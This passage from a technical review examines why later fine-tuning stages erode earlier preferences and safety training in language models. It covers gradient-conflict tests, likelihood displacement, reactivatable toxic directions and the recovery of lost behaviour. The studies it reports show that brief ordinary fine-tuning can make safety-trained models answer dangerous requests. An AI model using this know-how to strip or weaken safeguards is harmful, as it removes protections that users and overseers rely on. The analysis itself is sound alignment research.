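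Curvature after the first task explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting across the six tasks. BBQ and ToxiGen had the sharpest minima and the most forgetting on average, while SaFeRDialogues had a wide minimum and little forgetting. The fit is suggestive at best because it rests on six points, two of which are far from the rest.

The formula also implies that changing the model less in the second stage should reduce forgetting. In line with this, a higher learning rate for the second task led to more forgetting of the first. With a low rate, however, the model may not learn the new task well. Changing the first task's learning rate had no consistent effect.

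### Unequal losses across social groups

The loss can be larger for particular groups of people than it is on average. Ung and colleagues broke down the ToxiGen results by the group each statement was about. Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims after each of the three capability tasks. It fell by about 48 points after CQA2, 10 more than the average, and by about 14 points after ARC, roughly twice the average. The gaps were smaller on BBQ, where the worst-hit category lost between 2 and 5 points more than the average.

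Some group will always come out worst, but it would rarely be the same one in all three runs by chance alone. The runs may not be independent, however, because the researchers carried the best first-stage model forward each time. If that model did unusually well on one group by chance, later training of any kind would tend to lower that group's score the most. Still, a developer who checks only overall toxicity accuracy after fine-tuning could miss a serious failure for one group.

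### When later preference training changes little

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied a case where later training had little effect. They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instruction data, then trained them on standard preference data. During training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

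The supervised stage largely set the models' stances. Training on one dataset of real chats raised a 3B Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. The researchers describe the changes from preference training as minimal. The next table shows the largest change in any of the three stances after training on UltraFeedback with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), DPO or SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference model).

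| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 points | 13 points | 11 points |
| Immigration | 11 points | 12 points | 18 points |
| Climate change | 20 points | 10 points | 27 points |

"Minimal" understates some of these changes. The paper treats a 15-point rise in support for immigration, produced by another instruction dataset, as a real effect of supervised training, and the 27-point shift on climate change is larger. The changes are modest for DPO, at least.

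The likely reason is that the chosen and rejected responses in common preference datasets usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues generated a pair of responses for each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the chosen responses supported immigration, DPO shifted the 3B Llama model's support by 53 points. When the chosen responses opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. SimPO increased support by 15 points, and PPO barely changed it, probably because of its KL penalty, since weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

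Training on data that was neutral about stances left them mostly in place, whereas neutral data removed the artificial tokens. This may be because a stance runs through a whole answer and doesn't compete with style for a single position. The stances also came from supervised training on a large dataset rather than an earlier preference stage, so they may have been harder to remove than a preference learned from a few thousand pairs.

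## Why is an earlier preference lost, and is it erased or only suppressed?

An earlier preference may be lost because the two objectives push the model's weights in opposite directions. Bhandari and colleagues looked for such opposition and found almost none, but their test also failed to detect when objectives strongly helped each other, so it can't rule opposition out. The evidence on whether lost behaviour is erased is better. A few examples are often enough to restore refusals and facts that a model seems to have forgotten, so the later training probably suppressed much of this behaviour without erasing it. That evidence comes from safety tuning and factual recall, though, and preferences that fade during a second DPO stage may behave differently.

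### The test for opposed gradients

The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to every weight, and training takes small steps against it. If *g*<sub>1</sub> is the gradient of the earlier objective's loss and *g*<sub>2</sub> is that of the later one, a step of size η on the later objective changes the earlier loss by about

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\; g_1 \cdot g_2 = -\eta\,\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\cos(g_1, g_2)$$

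A cosine near −1 means that a step toward the later objective directly undoes progress on the earlier one. A cosine near +1 means that the step helps the earlier objective, and zero means that it has no immediate effect on it.

Bhandari and colleagues measured this cosine five to eight times during each second stage. They compared the gradient from the current training batch with the gradient of the earlier objective's DPO loss on a fixed batch of pairs. The average cosine ranged from −0.007 to +0.028 across the eight runs, equivalent to angles between 88.4° and 90.4°.

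They also treated all the adapter's weights as one long vector and measured how the second stage changed it. The change was 4.5% to 16.1% of the vector's length and nearly perpendicular to the vector in every run. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of direct opposition, and that indirect causes such as drift or unequal signal strength fit the results better. They call this evidence suggestive because it covers only adapter weights and a single reference batch. Raw adapter weights are also a poor basis for comparison, since very different values can produce the same model.

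### Why a cosine near zero settles little

This test can be checked against the published margins. If the cosine captured how the objectives interact, it should be clearly positive where the later stage helped the earlier objective. The last column below divides the change in the earlier objective's margin by the later objective's gain.

| Dataset | Earlier → later objective | Average gradient cosine | Change in earlier margin, relative to later objective's gain |
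|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmlessness → helpfulness | −0.004 | −28% |
| Anthropic | Helpfulness → harmlessness | −0.007 | −52% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity → coherence | 0.000 | −27% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence → verbosity | −0.002 | −5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness → helpfulness | −0.003 | +351% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness → harmlessness | +0.028 | +5% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following → honesty | +0.004 | +113% |
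| UltraFeedback | Honesty → instruction-following | −0.001 | +81% |

The two UltraFeedback objectives are almost the same, and training on either strongly improved the other, but their cosines are as close to zero as the other cosines. The run with the largest cosine had a small relative side effect. Since the cosine test missed such a strong mutual benefit, it could also miss a conflict between objectives.

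Noise probably explains much of this. A gradient from a small batch depends on the particular pairs in the batch as well as on the objective. Suppose every batch gradient combines a shared signal of length 1 with unrelated noise of length 10. Two batches from the *same* objective would then have a cosine of only about 0.01 (1/(1 + 100)). Bhandari and colleagues don't report the cosine between two batches of one objective, which would be the natural control.

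A cosine of −0.007 may not be due to chance. Two random directions in *n* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*n* in magnitude, which is roughly 0.0001 for the adapter's 83.9 million weights, so −0.007 is more than 60 times that size. But real gradients tend to share a much smaller set of directions, so chance alone is likely to produce cosines larger than 0.0001. Even so, a small negative cosine could do real harm if it persisted over hundreds of steps.

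The adapter comparison has a different problem. LoRA stores the change to each weight matrix as a product *BA* of two thin matrices. Developers usually start with *B* at zero and *A* full of small random numbers, so that the product is zero and the model is unchanged. The paper doesn't describe its initialisation. A common default draws each entry of *A* uniformly between −1/√*m* and 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of columns. The average squared entry is then 1/(3*m*), and a rank-32 matrix has 32*m* entries, so its squared length is about 32/3. With adapters on 7 matrices in each of 32 layers, or 224 in total, the untrained adapter would have a length of

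$$\sqrt{224 \times \tfrac{32}{3}} \approx 48.9$$

The reported vector lengths after the first stage are 48.8 to 49.4. If the researchers used this default, nearly all of the first-stage vector consists of random starting values, so movement perpendicular to it is weak evidence about whether the second stage undid what the first one taught.

If the second stage had exactly reversed the first, its movement would have a cosine of about −0.09 with the whole adapter vector, an angle of 95°. This assumes that both stages moved the adapter by about 9% of its length, as the second stage did in the Anthropic runs. The measured cosine of −0.007 makes a complete reversal unlikely, but a partial one is still possible. Comparing the second stage's movement with the first stage's movement alone, using the products *BA* instead of the raw entries, would be more informative.

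The distance moved is no better a guide, because it mostly tracks the length of training. The adapter moved by 4.5% in 58 steps, 5.1% in 69, about 9.2% in 281 and about 16.1% in 875. The distance therefore grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk.

### Opposition that comes early or late

Averaging the cosine over a whole stage could also hide brief opposition. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found such opposition in a language model trained on facts about fictitious people. When they switched to a new set of questions, the gradients of the old and new tasks initially pointed in opposite directions. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the old task's training had, and mostly reversed those earlier changes. Later steps were nearly perpendicular to them.

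Bhandari and colleagues say they typically measured every 100 steps. The shortest second stage had only 58, so that interval can't apply to every run, and it's unclear how well their measurements cover the start of training.

The two gradients can also come to oppose each other later, even if they are exactly perpendicular at the start. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* for models that have finished learning an earlier skill, such as refusing. A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this happens. Let the earlier preference depend only on *b*, with a loss of ½λ*b*², and let the later objective's loss be −*a* − *cab*. Training starts with both weights at zero.

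The later objective's first step changes only *a*, so it does no harm. But once *a* has grown, the term −*cab* makes it worthwhile to change *b* as well. After training for a short time *t*, the weights and the earlier loss are approximately

$$a \approx t \qquad\qquad b \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,t^2 \qquad\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda b^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\,\lambda c^2 t^4$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. In a real network, many weights act like *b*. Springer's team shows that the damage grows at least this fast early in training if the earlier skill depends on a few sharply curved directions and the later objective's curvature steers training towards them.

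Their experiments test parts of the theory but don't measure the fourth-power growth. They scored how much each fine-tuning run had changed the weights in directions that matter for safe answers. When they trained all the weights of models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, the score mostly separated datasets that made the model harmful from those that did little damage. With LoRA, the relationship was unclear. The theory is a good reason not to trust an initial cosine, but it doesn't yet explain the results of Bhandari and colleagues, who used LoRA.

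### What happens when the later data avoids conflict

Another way to test the gradient explanation is to choose later training examples that conflict as little as possible. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They used two published methods to pick the 100 examples that, judging by their gradients, were least likely to damage safety, and compared them with 100 random examples. They trained all the weights of three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two of which had extra safety training, and counted harmful answers to dangerous requests.

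| Starting model | Harmful answers before | After 100 random examples | After 100 low-conflict examples (first method) | After 100 low-conflict examples (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples helped in five of the six comparisons, but harmful answers stayed above 50% in all of them. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the loss is but isn't necessary for it. They also say that their results rule out gradient conflict as the primary cause. That goes too far, because the first method prevented about a third of the damage in the second row, and the least conflicting examples in Alpaca may still conflict somewhat.

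This was harsh supervised fine-tuning. Five passes over 100 examples come to only about 25 updates, yet a similar run on the original model also cut its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, from 68.6% to 55.0%. When the researchers trained LoRA adapters on 100 examples instead, the original Llama model gave harmful answers only 2.4% of the time. A DPO stage with LoRA is a much gentler change, so these percentages shouldn't be used to predict its effect.

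### Changes that spread to other prompts

If gradients don't conflict, a later objective can still affect an earlier one by changing something that the prompts have in common. The covariance rule for an ideal model compares only responses to the same prompt, but real networks generalise from one prompt to another. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how this happens in a small network that stores facts. The network represents the subject of each fact by a vector, or key:

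$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here μ is the part that all the keys share, *e*<sub>i</sub> is specific to fact *i*, and α sets how much the keys have in common. A training step on a new fact *b* changes the network's internal state for an old fact *a* in proportion to the overlap of their keys, *k*<sub>b</sub>·*k*<sub>a</sub>. The specific parts are almost perpendicular, so this overlap is close to α. If the corrections for many new facts point the same way, they add up, and the states of all the old facts shift together.

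A helpfulness stage might do the same to preferences. If most of its chosen responses comply fully with the request, the model could learn to comply, and this would carry over to any prompt it represents similarly, including a request for a robbery plan. Such a shift would also explain why the two halves of the Anthropic data affect each other even though they share almost no prompts and, as Bhandari and colleagues found, contain no pairs with reversed labels. It would also fit the roughly additive margins, because a shift caused by the later data should be about the same with or without an earlier stage. This is an analogy, however, since Palit's team studied facts, and nobody has measured such a shift in the sequential DPO runs.

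One way to understand unequal signal strength is that the size of the shift depends on how consistent the later data is. Harmlessness training after a helpfulness stage moved the adapter by about 9.1% in both the Anthropic and the PKU runs, but it raised the harmlessness margin by 0.971 in the Anthropic run and by 11.866 in the PKU run, about 12 times as much. Updates accumulate when most pairs teach the same simple distinction, such as refusal against compliance, and partly cancel out when the pairs are noisy or varied.

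A strong later signal can therefore outweigh a weak earlier preference in many individual pairs even while the average margin rises, as may have happened to helpfulness in the PKU data. But the strength of the later signal doesn't determine whether it weakens or reinforces the earlier preference. In UltraFeedback, strong later signals reinforced the earlier objective.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely too

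Some losses would not appear in the margins, because DPO can widen the gap between two responses while making both less likely, as in the earlier example of the second robbery plan. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that it affects held-out test pairs as well as the training data.

The lost probability may go to paraphrases of the chosen response, which does no harm, or to responses that mean the opposite. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they taught a 1-billion-parameter model called OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1% during training, while "Yes" became much more likely.

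A simplified example shows why. Suppose the model places words on a scale from negative to positive, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To favour "No" over "Never", training shifts the model towards the positive end, which favours "Yes" even more. A shift of size 2 multiplies the weight of a word at position *w* by *e*<sup>2*w*</sup>:

| Word | Position | Probability before | Probability after |
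|---|---|---|---|
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 5% | 0.1% |
| No (chosen) | −1 | 85% | 13.5% |
| Yes (not in the pair) | +1 | 10% | 86.4% |

"No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" and is now about 126 times as likely, so DPO has done its job, yet the model now usually says "Yes". In a real model each word has a long vector *W* in place of a position. Razin and colleagues prove that, when a model trains on one such pair, the log-probability of any other word *z* changes at a rate that depends on

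$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}})$$

plus a term that is the same for all words. If the chosen and rejected words are similar, subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share, including the meaning that the developer wanted to reinforce.

The same thing happened with full answers. Two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt. Refusals were marked as better than non-refusals, another model broke ties, and each chat model was trained with DPO on its own pairs. Although refusing was the only objective, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on test prompts were similar.

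For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to favour one refusal over another. Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals. The drop did not occur when training used human-labelled answers from a variety of models, or only the 5% of pairs whose two answers the model represented most differently. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure of superficial similarity, didn't predict which data would cause displacement.

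In this experiment, each model went through only one DPO stage, but its developers had already trained it to refuse, so an existing preference did weaken during later preference training. Displacement can't explain the lower margins in the Anthropic runs, because a margin falls only when the log-probability of the chosen response drops relative to that of the rejected one. Displacement might explain part of the loss that Huang and colleagues found in written answers. Researchers could check this by tracking the log-probability of the chosen responses separately from that of the rejected ones.

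### Does the old behaviour survive inside the model?

Preference training itself often leaves intact the behaviour it suppresses. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, before and after using DPO to make it less toxic. They trained a classifier that recognised toxic comments from the model's internal activity with 94% accuracy. They then searched the model for weight vectors that pointed in the same direction as the classifier, and found several that make insults and obscenities more likely when activated.

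DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the model's toxic vectors hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. Many tiny changes across the layers together moved the model's activations away from the regions that trigger the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating the vectors.

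This result suggests that a preference that suppresses something learned in pretraining can consist of a slight offset, which later training might disturb without teaching the model anything toxic. It doesn't show whether the offset survives once a later stage has overridden it.

Guo and colleagues looked more directly for traces of a lost preference. After fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama model on 100 ordinary examples, they read each layer's state as if it were the last layer's, to see which words it favoured for starting an answer to a harmful request. Words that begin a refusal still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but words that begin a compliant answer now gained strength sooner and ended up ahead. The model apparently still detected that the request called for a refusal.

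The researchers have weaker evidence for tracing the failure to the final layers. When they copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one, they recovered 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. That result is almost guaranteed, because only a rescaling step and the output matrix come after that layer, so copying its state is almost the same as copying the answer.

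They also found that the curvature associated with refusals grew 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. But they estimated curvature from the gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, which are small when that probability is high and grow as it falls. The loss of refusals may therefore have caused part of the increase.

### How quickly lost behaviour returns

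A simpler test is to retrain the model briefly and see how fast the old behaviour comes back.

| Study | What the model had lost | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Refusals, after 10 examples that recast it as an obedient agent | Trained it on 10 refusals | Safe answers rose from 0% to about 99% |
| Guo and colleagues | Refusals, after 100 ordinary examples | Trained it on 10 safety examples | Harmful answers fell to 0% |
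| Guo and colleagues | Refusals, after 5,000 ordinary examples | Trained it on 50 safety examples | Refusals recovered |
| Guo and colleagues | Refusals, after 100 ordinary examples | Began each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" | Harmful answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another |
| Zheng and colleagues | Answers to questions about fictitious people | Retrained it on questions about half of the people | Accuracy on the other half reached 96% |

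In the first four rows, fast recovery doesn't prove that any of the earlier safety training survived. Refusing is easy to learn, and ten examples might teach it to a model that had never refused before, so the right comparison is with a model that never had that training. A model whose answer starts with "I'm sorry" may continue with a refusal simply because refusals usually follow those words. A model that has learned to refuse everything would also get a perfect safety score. Guo and colleagues found that exam scores mostly held up after recovery, but such exams don't test whether the model now refuses ordinary requests.

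The last row is much stronger evidence. Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people with details such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of them and then taught it to answer questions about the same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

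To test what remained, they retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining data revealed none of the birthdays in the test, so the model could answer only if it still knew them. Accuracy recovered to almost 100% when retraining started from the point where accuracy had collapsed, and to 96% when it started from the end of the new task. The model had mainly lost the ability to use its knowledge to answer questions. Palit and colleagues also cite Kotha and colleagues (2024), who restored lost capabilities by changing the prompt, without retraining.

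None of these experiments retrained a model after a second DPO stage had weakened a preference from the first. Unlike a fact such as a birthday, a preference is also a general tendency that any new preference pairs could teach from scratch. A fair test would train two models on the same small set of helpfulness pairs, one that had learned helpfulness and then lost it, and one that had gone through only the later stage. If the first improved faster, some of the earlier preference must have survived.

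### Hidden at first, then worn away

Whether a loss is suppression or erasure may depend on how long the later training lasts. Palit and colleagues trained a language model on two sets of facts, A and B, then on new facts whose answers resembled those in B. Recall of set A dropped sharply, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then declined slowly and permanently.

Their small network explains the sequence. The new facts first shift all the internal states towards the new answers, which hides set A without changing how its facts relate to one another. The network also rescales each state to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the details that distinguish one fact from another. That helps at first, when the details of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right details, the shift becomes a hindrance, and training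 removes it. The old facts then become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts keep accumulating, and nothing reverses them.

When the researchers removed the common shift from a language model they had trained on the artificial data, the sudden collapse disappeared. In an ordinary pretrained model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. Erosion was the main problem when the new answers resembled the old ones. With Set B, accuracy fell throughout instead of collapsing suddenly, and removing the common shift hardly helped.

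The refusal results are at least compatible with this account, since 10 safety examples repaired the damage from 100 ordinary examples, while the repair after 5,000 ordinary examples used 50 safety examples. If preferences behave the same way, a short later stage would leave most of an earlier preference recoverable, and a long one would gradually destroy it. A single measurement at the end of a stage couldn't show whether the preference was still recoverable or had been destroyed.

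### Does alignment spring back?

When later training brings back an earlier behaviour, it is often one from pretraining, such as complying with any request. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this elasticity and explains it by treating training as data compression. Pretraining uses far more text than alignment does, so later changes should disturb what the model learned from alignment much more than what it learned from pretraining. In experiments on several models, training an aligned model back towards an earlier checkpoint produced a lower loss than training it forward.

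The theory also predicts that a more thoroughly aligned model will revert faster. In the supporting experiments, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises, models that had seen more aligned data performed better at first but deteriorated faster when the researchers trained them on data of the opposite kind. Larger models deteriorated more quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. The faster deterioration of models with more aligned data may partly be due to their better starting performance, which left more room for decline.

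The evidence is mixed when later training doesn't directly oppose the earlier stage. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, helpfulness training reduced safety far more in a model that had been trained for harmlessness than in one that hadn't, as elasticity would predict. In Bhandari and colleagues' runs, however, most drops in margin were no larger after an earlier stage than without one.

Guo and colleagues found that adding 256 safety examples made both Llama and Qwen models more fragile when they were later trained on 100 ordinary examples. But models with about 10,000 extra safety examples lost less than those with 256, in both model families and with two different sets of ordinary data. More alignment therefore doesn't always make a model revert faster, and the amount and variety of the earlier data may matter as much as how far that data moved the model.

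## Do stages of reinforcement learning forget less?

Reinforcement learning seems to forget less than supervised fine-tuning, probably because the model trains on its own responses. However, most of the evidence concerns skills, and the results for preferences conflict. One group of models still had 77% to 89% of their RLHF gains after four further stages of reinforcement learning. In another experiment, a stage of mathematics training lowered a Llama model's chat score from 29.2 to −0.1.

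### Why a model's own responses might protect it

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fixed the responses before training began. In on-policy training, the current model writes a batch of responses, a reward function scores them, and training updates the model before it writes the next batch.

The main studies on this question all use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, often eight. Each response gets an advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

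$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A response that the model never writes has no advantage, so training can't directly reinforce it.

This tends to keep changes small. Suppose a developer wants correct answers to a tax question, and the model has four possible answers. The table compares the model before training with two models that always answer correctly.

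| Answer | Before training | Closest correct model | Model trained on fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 40% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Correct and detailed | 20% | 31.25% | 0% |
| Correct, with advice to see an accountant | 4% | 6.25% | 100% |
| Wrong | 36% | 0% | 0% |

The correct model closest to the original drops the wrong answer and keeps the others in their old proportions. Its KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.64), or about 0.45. The last model learned from a dataset in which every answer happened to recommend an accountant, and its divergence is log(1/0.04), or about 3.22. Both models do the new task perfectly, but the last one also learned to always recommend an accountant, which the task didn't require. Because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, that behavior could spread to unrelated requests.

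On-policy training does not necessarily end exactly at the closest correct model. But at the start only one response in 25 recommends an accountant, so most of the reinforcement goes to answers the model already tends to give.

### The evidence from skills

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this idea on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They trained it to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. The GRPO runs rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings so they could compare ones that did equally well on the new task.

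They then tested older abilities on six benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Scores barely changed after reinforcement learning but dropped substantially after supervised fine-tuning. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a large loss in other areas.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for something that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the *new* task's prompts. A developer can measure this divergence without data from earlier stages. They average it over the original model's responses, whereas the RLHF penalty averages over the trained model's. The size, sparsity and rank of the weight changes did not predict forgetting under both methods.

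Reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of computation, so the researchers ran their most controlled tests on a small image classifier. They trained it to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it further on digits alone. For an image of an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the new task had many equally good solutions, as in the tax example. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models.

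The researchers also used the classifier to test directly whether reinforcement learning itself matters. They worked out which correct labels lay closest to the original model's predictions and used them for supervised training. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's results. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on what the model learns to predict rather than on which algorithm trains it.

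Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning also trains on bad responses, making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without this feature and concluded that the reduced forgetting came from on-policy data instead. DPO also learns from rejected responses, but they usually come from a fixed dataset, so it may lack the protection that on-policy training provides.

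### Why this may not carry over to preferences

None of these tests measured a preference from an earlier stage. The truthfulness and instruction-following benchmarks come closest, but the study didn't score preference pairs or count refusals.

KL divergence also measures only how far a model moves, not in which direction. Distance may be enough to predict damage to unrelated skills, because a large change is more likely to harm them than to help them. But a later stage can strengthen an earlier preference as well as weaken it. In the UltraFeedback runs by Bhandari and colleagues, the later stage moved the adapter further than in any of their other runs, and the earlier preference grew stronger.

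Training a model on its own responses isn't always enough to prevent forgetting either. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, chat models became less likely to refuse after training on answers they had written themselves. One version of Llama 2 got worse at rhyming after training on answers from the previous version. In both cases an earlier copy of the model wrote the responses, so the training was only partly on-policy. Harmon and colleagues reported similar amounts of forgetting from reinforcement learning and supervised training.

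The most striking evidence that reinforcement learning forgets little comes from robot control. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control model on one manipulation task after another, using GRPO and LoRA adapters without adding any method to prevent forgetting. On three sets of tasks, average forgetting was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points, where a negative value means that performance on earlier tasks improved. Final success rates were 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points below those of a model trained on all the tasks together.

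Hu and colleagues attribute this to the combination of a large pretrained model, LoRA and on-policy training, and report that removing any one of the three greatly increased forgetting. But the robot receives an instruction specifying its task, and its tasks don't reward opposite behaviour in the same situation, whereas preferences can.

### A pipeline that kept most of its RLHF gains

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of Nvidia models, with 8 or 14 billion parameters, that went through five stages of reinforcement learning. Two of the models always reason at length before answering, and a "unified" model can also answer immediately.

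All three began with supervised fine-tuning on a broad mix of data, including conversation, safety, mathematics and programming. RLHF came next, using a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. The later stages covered instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering, in that order. Most of their rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether an answer was correct or a program passed its tests.

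The table tracks the models' scores on ArenaHard, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges answers to difficult user requests. Of the study's measures, ArenaHard is the closest to what the models learned from RLHF.

| After | 8B reasoning model | 8B unified model | 14B reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.7 | 70.0 | 76.9 |
| RLHF | 89.9 | 90.1 | 93.1 |
| Instruction following | 86.3 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
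| Mathematics | 84.0 | 87.0 | 89.3 |
| Programming | 85.4 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Software engineering | 85.8 | 87.9 | 89.5 |

By the end, the models had lost between 2.2 and 4.1 points, which is 11% to 23% of what RLHF had added. Most of this mild loss happened during the instruction-following stage. Over the last three stages together, no model lost more than 0.7 points. Those stages had no KL penalty, so a penalty can't explain the stability.

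Wang and colleagues give several reasons why stages of reinforcement learning may forget less. The model generates its own training data, so it keeps using old behaviour that still earns a reward. The reward also doesn't depend on exact wording, so the model can keep its habits. And the rewards in different stages overlap, since both conversations and mathematical solutions benefit from clear answers without needless repetition.

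The argument about old behaviour has a gap, because during a mathematics stage the model writes only solutions to mathematical problems and gets no practice at giving advice or declining a dangerous request. A KL penalty has the same limitation when it covers only the current stage's prompts. The overlap between rewards is a more convincing explanation, because it gives a reason why later training would support the earlier preference, or at least not oppose it.

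The order of the stages also matters to this account, because Wang and colleagues put the general stages first so that general habits wouldn't overwrite specialised skills. RLHF made answers less wordy and repetitive, which left more room for reasoning within the length limit. It raised scores on one programming benchmark by 9 to 11 points, even though the RLHF data contained no competitive programming problems. The team had put mathematics and programming first in an earlier version of the pipeline, but found that starting with RLHF worked better.

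ArenaHard is a limited test of preferences because it measures the general quality of answers. The stage-by-stage results include no test of whether the models still refused dangerous requests. The RLHF data was partly meant to make the models harmless, so they could have lost some of that harmlessness unnoticed. Each model also went through the stages only once, and Wang and colleagues attribute many of the small changes to chance in the evaluation or the choice of checkpoint.

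### When two rewards conflict

Although Wang and colleagues claim that these stages resist forgetting, they expect forgetting when a new reward sharply conflicts with an earlier one and the two stages have similar prompts. They give the example of one stage that rewards concise answers and another that rewards detailed, step-by-step reasoning.

Their own results contain such a conflict. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Although the RLHF training was fully on-policy, the models' IFEval scores fell by 14 to 21 points during it, from 66–71% to 46–56%. The researchers explain that the RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, while the reward model sometimes scored answers that people liked higher than answers that obeyed every constraint.

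The instruction-following stage then raised the scores to between 81% and 90%, but it risked undoing what the models had learned from RLHF. In early experiments, the reward came only from a program that checked the constraints, so a badly written summary could get the full reward if it had fewer than 300 words. The models' ArenaHard scores fell in these experiments.

For the two reasoning models, the team fixed this by bringing back the reward model from RLHF. If *z* is how many standard deviations a response's quality score lies above the average for its group, the combined reward is

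$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z) & \text{if the response meets every constraint} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A summary that exceeds the word limit scores 0. One within the limit scores 1.5 if its quality is average, about 1.73 if it is one standard deviation better, and about 1.27 if it is one standard deviation worse. Better writing therefore raises the score only when the summary stays within the limit.

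The team used a different fix for the unified model, limiting its instruction-following training to responses given immediately, without reasoning. The model lost just 2.1 points on ArenaHard in this stage, but ArenaHard tested it *with* reasoning, so the score may not reflect damage to its answers without reasoning.

Because the mild losses in the instruction-following stage came after deliberate efforts to limit them, they don't show what unprotected training would have done. The mathematics, programming and software stages had no such protection, so they are better evidence that reinforcement learning can preserve earlier preferences.

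### When mathematics follows chat

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) report much less stable results in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They found that forgetting was still a serious problem when they trained models on chat and mathematics in sequence, though they acknowledge earlier work, including *Retaining by Doing* (2025), that suggests reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning.

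The experiments used the pretrained versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the chat stage, the models answered about 7,500 prompts from real users and a reward model scored the answers, so this stage taught preferences. In the mathematics stage, the models worked on about 8,500 problems and got a reward for correct answers. Each stage lasted two epochs.

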